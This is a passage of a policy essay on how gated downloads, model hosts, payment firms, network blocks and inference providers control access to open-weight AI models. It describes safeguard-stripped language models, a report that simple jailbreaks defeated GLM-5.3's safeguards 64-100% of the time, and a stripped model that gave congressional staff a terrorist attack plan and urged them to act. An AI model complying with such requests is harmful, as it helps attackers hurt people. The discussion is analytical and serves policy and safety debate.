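Other proposals depend on keeping the model on a server. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) adapts rules against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their users, software would screen the biological sequences a model generates, and operators would watch for behaviour that did not match a user's stated research. Someone running a downloaded model could easily avoid the last two measures, so a gated download could rely only on the institution vouching for the user.

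Much of this is still at the planning stage. NTI intends to define the risk tiers more precisely and build a platform that demonstrates managed access. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to tier access to the data and biological AI tools on its pandemic-preparedness platform.

### The LLaMA leak and the chance of another

Meta released its first LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and approved applicants case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to a BitTorrent copy of the files on the anonymous forum 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta kept approving researchers, but people could now get the models without its approval.

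A simple calculation shows why this was always likely. Suppose a publisher gives the weights to n people, and each of them leaks the files with probability p, independently of the others. Leaks here include thefts and accidents. Each person keeps the files private with probability 1 − p, so all of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5,000 people receive a model's weights and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

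| Chance that each recipient leaks | 50 recipients | 500 recipients | 5,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

The chance of a leak depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of leaks. Cutting the group to a tenth of its size therefore helps about as much as making every member ten times less likely to leak, and it is usually easier. At p = 0.1%, a publisher can approve at most 51 people and keep the chance of a leak below 5%. The chance also grows with the time people keep their copies. If p is 0.1% per year, the chance of a leak is about 39% for 50 people over ten years, the same as for 500 people over one year.

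The assumption that copies leak independently is questionable. Suppose the 5,000 recipients work at 100 universities, 50 at each, and every university keeps its copies on one shared server. If the only danger is a break-in, with a 0.1% chance at each university, every copy still has a 0.1% chance of leaking. But there are only 100 separate chances of a break-in, so the probability of at least one leak drops to 9.5%.

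Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. If a publisher thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 5,000 people is about 70%, because a leak is far from certain if p is 0.01%. So 99.3% is too precise, and probably too high for groups that share servers or security practices.

For small groups, the assumption that recipients act independently hardly matters. However their behaviour is related, the chance of at least one leak can never exceed the number of recipients multiplied by each one's chance of leaking. For 50 people at 0.1% each, that limit is 5%, and the formula gives 4.9%.

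The main difficulty is that nobody has measured p. Vetting should lower it by keeping out people who apply in order to leak the model, and one such person is enough to make the weights public. Publishers could lower it further by marking each recipient's copy differently, since people may be more careful with a copy that can be traced to them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions watermarks in the weights that remain identifiable after someone modifies the model. But a model that only 50 people have is a more attractive target for thieves, which would raise p.

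A gate can also apply to the publisher's own staff. On Hugging Face, members of an organisation can normally access its gated models without a request. Publishers can now require most members to request access, though administrators and the person who created the repository keep direct access.

Restricting weights to a small, vetted group can keep them from spreading, at least for a while. With thousands of recipients, a gate mostly delays the spread, by about a week in LLaMA's case. A delay can still be useful if, for example, software companies use it to fix flaws that the model could exploit.

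### Costs to users

Gates reduce privacy even when they keep nobody out. To test a competitor's model, a company's engineers may have to give the competitor their names and email addresses, and the competitor can see when each of them applied. A researcher looking for faults in a model has to identify themselves to the developer they may later criticise, and the developer can then block them.

Rejected users may never learn why they were turned away, because publishers can include an explanation of up to 200 characters but do not have to. In the forum thread *Hugging Face Gated Community*, someone whose request for a Llama 3.2 model failed reports "reason unknown". In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart, who gives an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, asks Meta to reconsider refusing access to an image model for academic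 research on robots. Rejected users cannot apply again, so a public message was one of the few options left. Two posts are too few to show how often this happens, and neither shows why Meta refused.

Checks on institutional affiliation are hardest on people who have none, such as independent researchers, hobbyists and scientists between jobs. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, already requires an institutional email address. Carter and Butchello want criteria that allow for legitimate users in unusual circumstances, and suggest server access for people who cannot meet the requirements for the weights. Server access lets more people use a model, but it also lets the operator see what they ask. Solaiman and colleagues note that such monitoring raises concerns about surveillance, particularly when users enter sensitive or proprietary data.

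Country exclusions apply regardless of why someone wants a model. If a publisher blocks downloads from the EU, a student in Lyon who follows the rules cannot download the model, but someone nearby using a VPN can. The student may still find an ungated derivative on the same host, unless the licence forbids that too.

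## How hosts decide which models to remove

Gating is mostly the publisher's choice, but a host can remove a model without the publisher's consent. Hugging Face's first terms of service, dated 31 May 2021, let the company remove anything "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. The terms included little detail about what might count as a concern, and the company did not write a content policy until after a dispute over one model in 2022.

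### GPT-4chan and the first content policy

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces the policy back to a prank. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He called it GPT-4chan, let it post on the board more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser. When a graduate student prompted it with harmless tweets, it produced a racial slur on the first attempt and an antisemitic conspiracy theory on the third.

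Three days after the upload, Delangue wrote that he did not support the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Without those features, mainly people with technical skill would be able to use the model. Staff later decided to block it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study or detect hateful speech. Hugging Face had no rule for settling the dispute.

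The company published its first content policy that August. The policy set guidelines for comments, but for models it offered only a public discussion, with no stated principles. A revision in June 2023 applied one list of restricted content to everything on the site. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Some entries on the list restrict content for its purpose, such as code "designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorized access" to a computer, and others for its results, such as harm to people or a breach of someone's rights or licence.

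A list this broad lets staff justify almost any removal, so it matters whether they apply it evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes a case where they did not. The company removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder said one was removed because the underlying software's terms prohibited making models for "political purposes" and Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. Both reasons also applied to models of Joe Biden, which stayed up. Perhaps nobody had complained about those, but China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, which made a political motive easy to suspect.

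### From upload to appeal

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary.

1. **Upload.** Users must take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that their files could help produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Software then scans the files for malicious code and shows the result to anyone thinking of downloading them, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. The scan looks for files that would attack the user's own computer. It does not test what the model will generate.
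2. **Report.** Anyone can report a repository as an ethical problem, a legal problem, broken or "other". Hugging Face's *Moderation* warns that this opens a public discussion. The company also accepts private reports, which someone who has found a fake nude of themselves would presumably prefer.
3. **Review.** Staff act immediately on clear violations. They judge other cases one at a time and ConductAtlas notes that they can moderate material outside the listed categories. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the method as analysing the tensions in each context, with discussion open to the whole company and its users.
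4. **Response.** Staff choose a measure, from a warning label to a ban.
5. **Appeal.** The uploader can complain to the company's legal department. Users in the EU can also go to a certified outside body for settling disputes.

The mildest response is a label, such as Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag, which warns visitors before they see a model's page. A host can also ask the publisher to add a gate, or leave a repository up but remove it from search results, a change the publisher may never notice.

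Hugging Face can also disable a page until its owner fixes it. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member called no-mad told the owner of a web app that the company had flagged it because of images in its gallery. The owner could still edit the app, and only had to remove the images or add safeguards, then reply to the notice. The owner of a model often has nothing comparable to edit, because the objection is to the weights themselves.

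Removal takes down one repository, while suspension cuts a user off from everything they have uploaded, including models that broke no rules. ConductAtlas points out that the policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering a complaint. A business that depends on its account could wait indefinitely for an answer.

GitHub offers both sides more recourse. GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* describes an internal complaints process that covers actions its staff took and actions they declined to take. Someone can therefore appeal if GitHub removed their files or if it didn't act on their report. The right to appeal inaction matters in the disputes below, where most of the complaints are about models that stayed up.

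### Why models are harder to judge than posts

A moderator can read a post in seconds but can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights. Gorwa and Veale identify two problems. First, a model can contain content that it memorised from its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Second, a model can combine scattered facts into information that appears in no single document, such as a stranger's biography. The host usually can't see the training data, and even if it could, the problem might not appear until someone entered a prompt that triggered it.

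Moderators therefore rely heavily on names, descriptions, sample outputs and whatever else the uploader has posted. Transformer's 2025 investigation, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, describes a video model of a celebrity with an innocuous file name. The model's purpose was apparent from the folder it was stored in, which was full of models for making pornography. Descriptions can also make a model sound more dangerous than it is. An uploader who boasts that a model writes working ransomware may only be advertising, and nobody can tell without testing it.

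Some tests take little work. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics reports giving nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face an AI-generated picture of a woman and one short instruction to undress her, which seven of them did. Testing whether a model can break into computers takes much more work, since it requires isolated systems to attack, many attempts, and people who can tell a working attack from a failed one that looks plausible.

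Suppose such a test takes eight rented GPUs ten hours, at $3 per GPU per hour. Each test would cost $240, not counting pay for people to read the results. Testing 6,500 suspicious models would cost $1.56 million, which a large host could probably afford. Testing all 3 million models on Hugging Face would cost $720 million. Most of those models are small and would be cheaper to test, but a host would still need a way to choose which ones to test.

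Cheap automated screening has its own difficulty, because harmful models are rare. Suppose 10,000 of the 3 million are harmful, and a screen catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones:

- harmful models flagged: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- harmless models flagged: 2,990,000 × 0.02 = 59,800

Only about one in seven of the 69,300 flagged models would be harmful, so if the host removed them all, it would delete about six harmless models for every harmful one. Checking them all by hand at ten minutes each would take one person nearly six years.

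Even with a perfect test, a host couldn't know how people would use a model after downloading it. The same model can help either a company or a thief find security holes in the company's network.

### Fake nude images

Models that make fake nudes of a named person should be easy for hosts to judge. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent". A small add-on file that lets a pornographic image model reproduce one woman's face has hardly any plausible purpose besides making fake nudes of her.

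Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) nevertheless found one user with more than a dozen such files targeting prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior US judge. The file names showed that the add-ons were meant for a model that people mainly use to make pornography. A year earlier, Transformer and 404 Media had each reported on similar files targeting celebrities, hundreds in all. Hugging Face removed some, but Transformer found that many remained and that most of the uploaders it had identified still seemed to have their accounts.

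This is probably because Hugging Face mostly waits for reports, and journalists send them in batches. The difficulty of judging models doesn't explain it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitate identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, just by analysing the information posted with them. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. If outside researchers can find such models from their descriptions, a host can too.

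In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai adopted a simpler rule and banned all models of real people. Its moderators now have to check only whether the person exists and no longer have to judge what the uploader intended. But the ban also covers satire and models of people who agreed to be imitated. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users copied many of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules were looser.

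Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, small web apps on its site that let visitors use a model without downloading it. AI Forensics reviewed nearly 500 of them and found signs of output moderation in only 3%. It also set up its own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what people asked for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly all the targets were women, and nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

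Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue two days after the findings came out (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked what review a Space goes through before the public can use it and how many tools the company had removed. She also asked about the company's reported position that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform is technically impossible.

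A week later AI Forensics announced that it had built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce fake nudes, and had run it on Hugging Face's Spaces. The company may well be right that inspecting every request to thousands of apps written by strangers is impractical, but a host could test each popular app with a sample picture, and repeat the test periodically in case the uploader changes the app. This would catch the apps that now comply with a single plain request, which seem to be most of the popular ones.

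### Safeguard-stripped models

Language models stripped of their safeguards are a harder case, because most of what they can do is lawful. Their number has grown quickly, although the counts disagree. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, put the number on Hugging Face at about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026. It draws on research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. In September, NCITE (2026) reported more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories in 2025 with a broader keyword search.

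The differences probably come from the search terms rather than a fall in numbers. All the counts depend on uploaders labelling their own work, and they count repositories, so compressed copies of the same model are counted separately. Even the highest count is about 0.3% of the models on Hugging Face. If the company started removing models by label, uploaders would soon use different labels. It could look at accounts instead, because models from the top twenty uploaders accounted for nearly 86% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data.

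In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3, the successor to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3 behind a click-through gate, which the uploader said refused 7.5% of harmful requests. A third version, from someone else, also stayed up, although its page included the description "built for offensive cybersecurity" and a claim that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others. It may have acted on a single complaint, or staff may have checked only the models' names.

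GLM-5.3 drew attention for what it can do unmodified. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) gives the scores in *Open weights, no brakes*. On a test of building complete attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap small enough to be chance. On 100 harder tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

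One researcher also had GLM-5.3 search for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its warnings warrant some caution. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had assessed the model twelve days earlier and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

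The most important finding for hosts is that Fasano and colleagues got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. In a separate test, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. An attacker can therefore already get most of what they want from the original, and a stripped copy mainly saves them effort. But stripping a better-protected model makes a big difference. Sokhansanj found that unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and modified ones with far more.

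### "Designed for" and "capable of"

Hugging Face's rule on hacking covers content "designed to" damage or break into computers. A model stripped of its safeguards is not necessarily designed for that, as Stokel-Walker notes, even if it will help anyone who asks. Gorwa and Veale set out three things a host could judge, which they compare to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

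| What the host judges | Evidence it needs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Names, descriptions, neighbouring files | Keeps a harmful model with a bland description |
| Actual use | Reports of real misuse | Acts only after the harm, and rarely hears of private use |
| Likely use | Tests of what the model can do | Removes useful general models |

Intended use takes the least effort to judge and is the easiest criterion to disguise. If Hugging Face removed the October model for its name, the uploader could have posted the same file again under a more innocuous one. Stated purposes are also ambiguous. For example, "offensive cybersecurity" is a legitimate profession in which companies pay people to attack their systems and report what they find.

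GitHub gives more weight to how code is actually used. Since 2021 its rules have allowed attack code that serves security research, and it restricts such code mainly when someone is using GitHub to spread it in an ongoing attack. That approach suits a host whose own servers are part of the attack, but a host can't see what a criminal does with a language model running on their own computer.

A strict capability rule would avoid both problems but would remove far too many models. The host would have to remove the original GLM-5.3 and every later model that is as good at programming, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. The host would also have to test each release, since a rule based on the harder of Anthropic's two tests would have allowed GLM-5.2 but not its successor.

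Hosts can better judge a derivative model by what the change added. To find out, they can give the derivative and its parent the same requests and compare the results. An add-on for fake nudes adds a real person's likeness and very little else. Further training on attack code may make a model more skilled, in which case it should score higher than its parent. Stripping safeguards makes a model refuse fewer requests, and the size of that change depends on how firmly the parent refused.

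This comparison takes less guesswork than reading descriptions, and it explains why the nude add-ons are much easier to judge than stripped language models. But a stripped copy of a badly protected model would look almost harmless, because its parent already complied with most requests. A host using only this test would therefore be most lenient toward copies of models whose original developers had been most careless. The host would also have to look at the parent, and removing a major company's main release is a much bigger step than removing a hobbyist's copy of it.

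### For and against removing stripped models

The main argument for removal is that ready-made uncensored models lower the skill that misuse requires. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that stripping a model's safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip a model themselves, but distinguishes this from offering finished models to everyone. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models.

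NCITE has made the case to Congress with live demonstrations. In September 2026, congressional staff asked a model stripped of its safeguards how to plan a terrorist attack and whether they should carry it out. It gave them a plan and told them to go ahead, which could be dangerous encouragement for someone isolated and angry. The exchange is good evidence that such models will answer anything, but much weaker evidence that the plans would work or contain more than a determined person could find elsewhere.

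People who oppose removal point to lawful uses. Security researchers need models that won't refuse to discuss an attack. Samuel Hunter, who helps lead NCITE's research on these models, told NPR that police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for stripping safeguards, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

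*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's investigation, reports experts' differing views on unrestricted models. Woodward agrees that they help defenders. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models come to refuse requests, wants a compromise that lets people customise models without removing every safeguard.

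Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is only weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because investigators often take months to explain an attack and private use leaves the developer no record.

People on both sides of the debate over removing models with stripped safeguards tend to overlook that the ease of stripping them weakens their own case. If criminals can easily strip the safeguards themselves, so can professional defenders, who are at least as skilled. Removal then affects only people who can download a model but can't alter one, such as students, hobbyists and unskilled offenders. It is worthwhile if the unskilled offenders would do more harm with these models than the students and hobbyists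 would do good. That is doubtful for most stripped models, which are small and not very capable. The case for removal is considerably stronger for stripped copies of the models that are best at hacking.

A host could restrict those few models to properly vetted users instead of removing them. But Hugging Face leaves vetting to the publisher, who for these models is usually the person who removed the safeguards.

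## Payment firms, cloud providers and networks that hosts depend on

A model host is a customer of other companies. It rents storage, pays a content delivery network to carry its files, registers a domain name and, if it charges users, needs a firm to process card payments. Any of these suppliers can threaten to drop the host unless it changes its rules. An internet provider can block its subscribers from reaching a host even if it has no contract with that host.

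| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | How easily a host can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card processor | Payments and the host's public pages | Income from cards | Easily, unless other processors object too |
| Cloud storage company | Account details, traffic, unencrypted files | All downloads | Slowly, because of the amount of data |
| Content delivery network | Which files go to which internet addresses | Fast downloads | Within days or weeks, perhaps at a higher price |
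| Domain registrar | The name and who registered it | Visits through that name | Easily, but old links and software settings break |
| Internet provider | Which site a subscriber connects to, and how much data moves | Access from its own network | Not at all; users need a VPN or a mirror |

Most of these companies can't single out one model. Encryption hides the repository's name from an internet provider, although a 750 GB transfer suggests that someone is downloading a large model. A delivery network can see individual files but can't judge what the weights do any better than the host can. A supplier that objects to a model must therefore either persuade the host to remove it or stop serving the host.

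Storage is probably the hardest service to replace. Hugging Face held just over 30 petabytes in 2024. Copying that much over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take about four weeks and cost about $1.5 million at five cents per gigabyte. The old supplier would also have to keep the files available during the transfer.

In December 2023, OctoML stopped renting computing power to Civitai, a major model host whose users generated images on OctoML's machines. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* cites internal communications indicating that OctoML knew some users were making sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. OctoML first blocked all sexually explicit images and then ended the contract. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML cited its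 commitment to "safe and responsible use of AI". Civitai still offers image generation, so it evidently found another supplier. There seems to be no public case of a storage company, delivery network or registrar dropping a major model host.

### The Civitai payment dispute

Civitai lets people download models for free and earns money from memberships and from Buzz, a currency that users spend to generate images on the site. A card processor can cut off much of the income that pays for the downloads, though it can't stop the downloads themselves.

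At first Civitai could change payment processors without much trouble. Civitai's *Paddle* (2024) announced a move in August 2024 to a new processor that also let users pay through PayPal and Alipay. But in January 2025, by Civitai's own account to its users nine months later (Civitai, 2025), payment processors told it to "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments". (NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual or otherwise mature material.) Civitai did not name the processors.

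Civitai tried to satisfy payment processors with partial restrictions. In April, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped creators from earning money on content that imitated real people, and made such content harder to find.

These changes weren't enough to keep Civitai's card processor. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that the processor would drop the site that Friday. It left a day early, without warning. Some users asked why Civitai didn't drop the new rules, since they had failed to keep the processor. Civitai replied that specialist processors, which take on riskier clients, would not talk to it without those rules.

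The specialists wanted Civitai to go further. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but payment was probably the more immediate reason, because Civitai described the ban as a condition of continuing the talks and said that it had to finish the removals that week.

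Civitai hoped to accept cards again in June. In the meantime, it sold gift cards and experimented with cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The loss of card payments may not explain the whole drop, because the new bans probably drove some customers away too. Civitai stayed open, and people could still download the models it had not banned.

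Card payments returned in October, but only through Stripe on Civitai Green, a separate site without mature content. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) credited the return to improved moderation, which let the company add new banned categories within hours. Moderation may well have helped, but limiting card payments to a site without mature content was close to what the processors had demanded in January.

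Stripe has enforced its published rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* had earlier found the company doing business with Civitai, although those rules excluded adult content.

Other hosts came under the same pressure. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, restricted models for pornography and celebrity images, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported. In April 2026 Civitai split into civitai.com for general audiences and civitai.red for mature content, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*.

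Civitai's split into two sites separates its audiences more than its models. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's updates, describes a November feature that gives a model a different title, description and cover on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but both sites offer the same downloadable files.

### Network blocking in China

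A government can make a host unreachable without the host's cooperation. In October 2023, Hugging Face acknowledged "regrettable accessibility issues in China" and said it could do little about government regulations (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*). It was not clear when the block had begun. By late that year, people in China needed a VPN to reach the site, according to L-Squared's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*.

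Network blocks usually apply to domain names or internet addresses, so they block a site's harmless models along with its dangerous ones. They can also miss parts of a service that use another domain name. Hugging Face's small web apps run under hf.space, which stayed reachable in China long after the main site became unreachable there. Users in the forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China* report that hf.space has since become unreachable too.

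The evidence for this later block is weaker because connections fail for many reasons. *Is Huggingface blocked in China*, a guide from the network-measurement site Voidly, says access from the mainland is often unreliable but warns that its own signals are not proof of government blocking.

Alibaba launched ModelScope in November 2022, before the first reports of the block. The block cut off Hugging Face, ModelScope's main rival, for anyone without a VPN, and developers began to build ModelScope into their software. Documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models on Mintlify recommends ModelScope when Hugging Face is unavailable and for faster downloads in Asia. Xinference, a program for running models, switches to ModelScope automatically on computers set to Simplified Chinese, according to Xinference's *Download Sources*. Dragonfly now supports both hosts directly and calls them the world's two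 largest model hubs. These software settings are probably better evidence of ModelScope's growth than the size of its catalogue, because they determine where many people's downloads come from.

The block doesn't keep foreign models out of China. Xinference's instructions also give the address of a Hugging Face mirror, which users can reach by changing one setting. The block also didn't stop Chinese developers from publishing abroad. By 2025 Chinese publishers had a larger share of Hugging Face's downloads of new models than American publishers did, despite the warning in L-Squared's article that "We will inevitably be behind". Large companies could upload to both hosts. Students and small firms without a VPN probably found this harder, which download figures would not show.

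### Inference services and rented hardware

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models even if they can download them. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) describes such models as available but not accessible. Solaiman, who heads global policy at Hugging Face, notes that the cost of running them keeps out harmful users as well as researchers.

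People who can't afford the hardware to run a model can rent it from a company, which becomes a second point where access can be controlled. Eight suitable GPUs cost about $256,000 to buy, or $24 an hour to rent at $3 each. A buyer would have to use them continuously for well over a year before buying became cheaper than renting. Renting them for one day, for example to have a model search a browser for security flaws, would cost $576.

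How much a cloud provider can check depends on what it sells. An inference service handles every request and answer, so it can filter both. A company that rents out bare GPUs knows who is paying, how long they rent and how much data they move, but normally doesn't inspect what they run. It can close a suspicious customer's account, but may not notice anything suspicious without an outside tip.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models on commercial services. Major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them, though this doesn't mean the measures resist evasion. Ansari judged the measures workable against users of low to medium skill when the provider cooperates, but none adequate if a capable state runs the service. The ratings were mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed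 exactly on five.

Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in refusals without affecting filters that the provider runs outside the model. An inference service could therefore offer a model stripped of its safeguards and still block requests for malware. A customer who ran the same model on rented GPUs would face no such filter.

Several researchers want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Ansari notes that this is easier for training, where a few large customers book many machines for a long time, than for inference, where automated programs send huge numbers of small requests. A user can also spread requests over many accounts. Checking the requests themselves would catch more, but would intrude more on privacy.

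Even a provider that can see every message will miss some misuse. Solaiman gives the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 after using ChatGPT to work on his plan. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could have read everything he wrote to it.

Open weights also let customers switch providers. If one provider bans someone from using Kimi K3, they can try the other six, so control is only about as strict as the least strict provider. Compression and cheaper hardware weaken control further by letting people run models on their own machines. The table gives rough requirements for a model with 750 billion parameters. It allows 20% more memory than the weights take up and assumes NVIDIA H200s with 141 GB of memory, at $32,000 each.

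| Bits per parameter | Memory needed | GPUs | Cost of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,800 GB | 13 | $416,000 |
| 8 | 900 GB | 7 | $224,000 |
| 4 | 450 GB | 4 | $128,000 |
| 2 | 225 GB | 2 | $64,000 |
| 1 | 113 GB | 1 | $32,000 |

These are minimums, because servers usually come with four or eight GPUs and heavily compressed versions need somewhat more memory than the formula gives. Heavy compression also makes a model's answers worse. But a user who can tolerate slow output doesn't need GPUs for the whole model, because 225 GB fits in the ordinary memory of a large workstation. Developers also keep fitting more capability into smaller models. Cloud companies therefore probably have the most control over the largest models soon after release, and less as time passes.

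### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

Many developers use OpenRouter instead of dealing with inference services one by one. It passes each request to a suitable model and provider. When Stripe announced in August 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company, it said OpenRouter offered more than 400 models from over 80 providers. OpenRouter says it has about 8 million users, and it keeps roughly 5% of the spending it handles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stripe reportedly finalizes deal to buy AI model router OpenRouter* (2026). Stripe did not disclose the price. Bloomberg put it above $7 billion, while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than $8 billion, mostly in stock.

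A router helps customers get around a single provider's refusal, because they can switch providers without rewriting code. But the router can also drop a model or ban a customer across all 80 providers at once. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls it a "strategic control point". Most leading AI companies are already Stripe customers, so Stripe could apply a rule against some type of model to both payments and routing.

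Neither company has announced such a rule. Constellation Research's *Stripe buys OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter says it will run independently and route requests in the user's interest. But OpenRouter also expects to benefit from Stripe's experience with fraud and abuse. Two weeks later NVIDIA announced its purchase of Hugging Face, so two major routes to open-weight models may soon belong to companies that sell other products to the same customers.

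### Private rules and business risk

Critics object that these firms decide what people may publish, and which models are too dangerous to share, without public rules or a right of appeal. The Civitai dispute supports this objection, because users learned of the processors' demands only through Civitai, which neither named the firms nor published their conditions. Civitai lets people appeal when it removes their models, but a successful appeal can't change a condition that a processor has set, so someone whose harmless model of an actor is removed under such a condition has nobody to appeal to.

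The firms can reply that they bear legal and reputational risk for customers they don't control. Suppose a processor earns $100,000 a year from a host and estimates a 1% annual chance of a scandal that would cost it $20 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, twice what it earns, so it should drop the host. If better moderation cut the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss would fall to $40,000 and the host would be worth keeping. The same reasoning would apply to cloud companies if the US made them liable for hosting Chinese models, as some have proposed.

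This explains why a firm might refuse a customer, but not why it would be secretive about it. OctoML had an especially good reason to refuse, because its own machines were producing the images. A processor could publish its conditions, give a month's notice and explain its decision without much more risk, although detailed rules would help some people evade them. Notice and reasons matter most when a host has no other provider to turn to. Civitai could change processors in 2024, but in 2025 it went almost five months without card payments, despite approaching every specialist processor willing to talk to it.

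## How much a removal reduces access

Removing a model does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 15 million downloads of models of real people, an average of more than 400 per model. Civitai's later ban could only affect people who did not yet have a model and would have gone to Civitai for it. How many of those people still get the model depends on what other copies exist and how much effort they will make to find one.

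### What happens after a removal

When a platform removes a model, the repository's address stops working immediately, and so does any script that fetches the model by name. Links from tutorials, forum posts and related models lead to an error page. Search engines drop the page over the following days or weeks, so fewer people discover it. Someone who was only curious will often try a different model.

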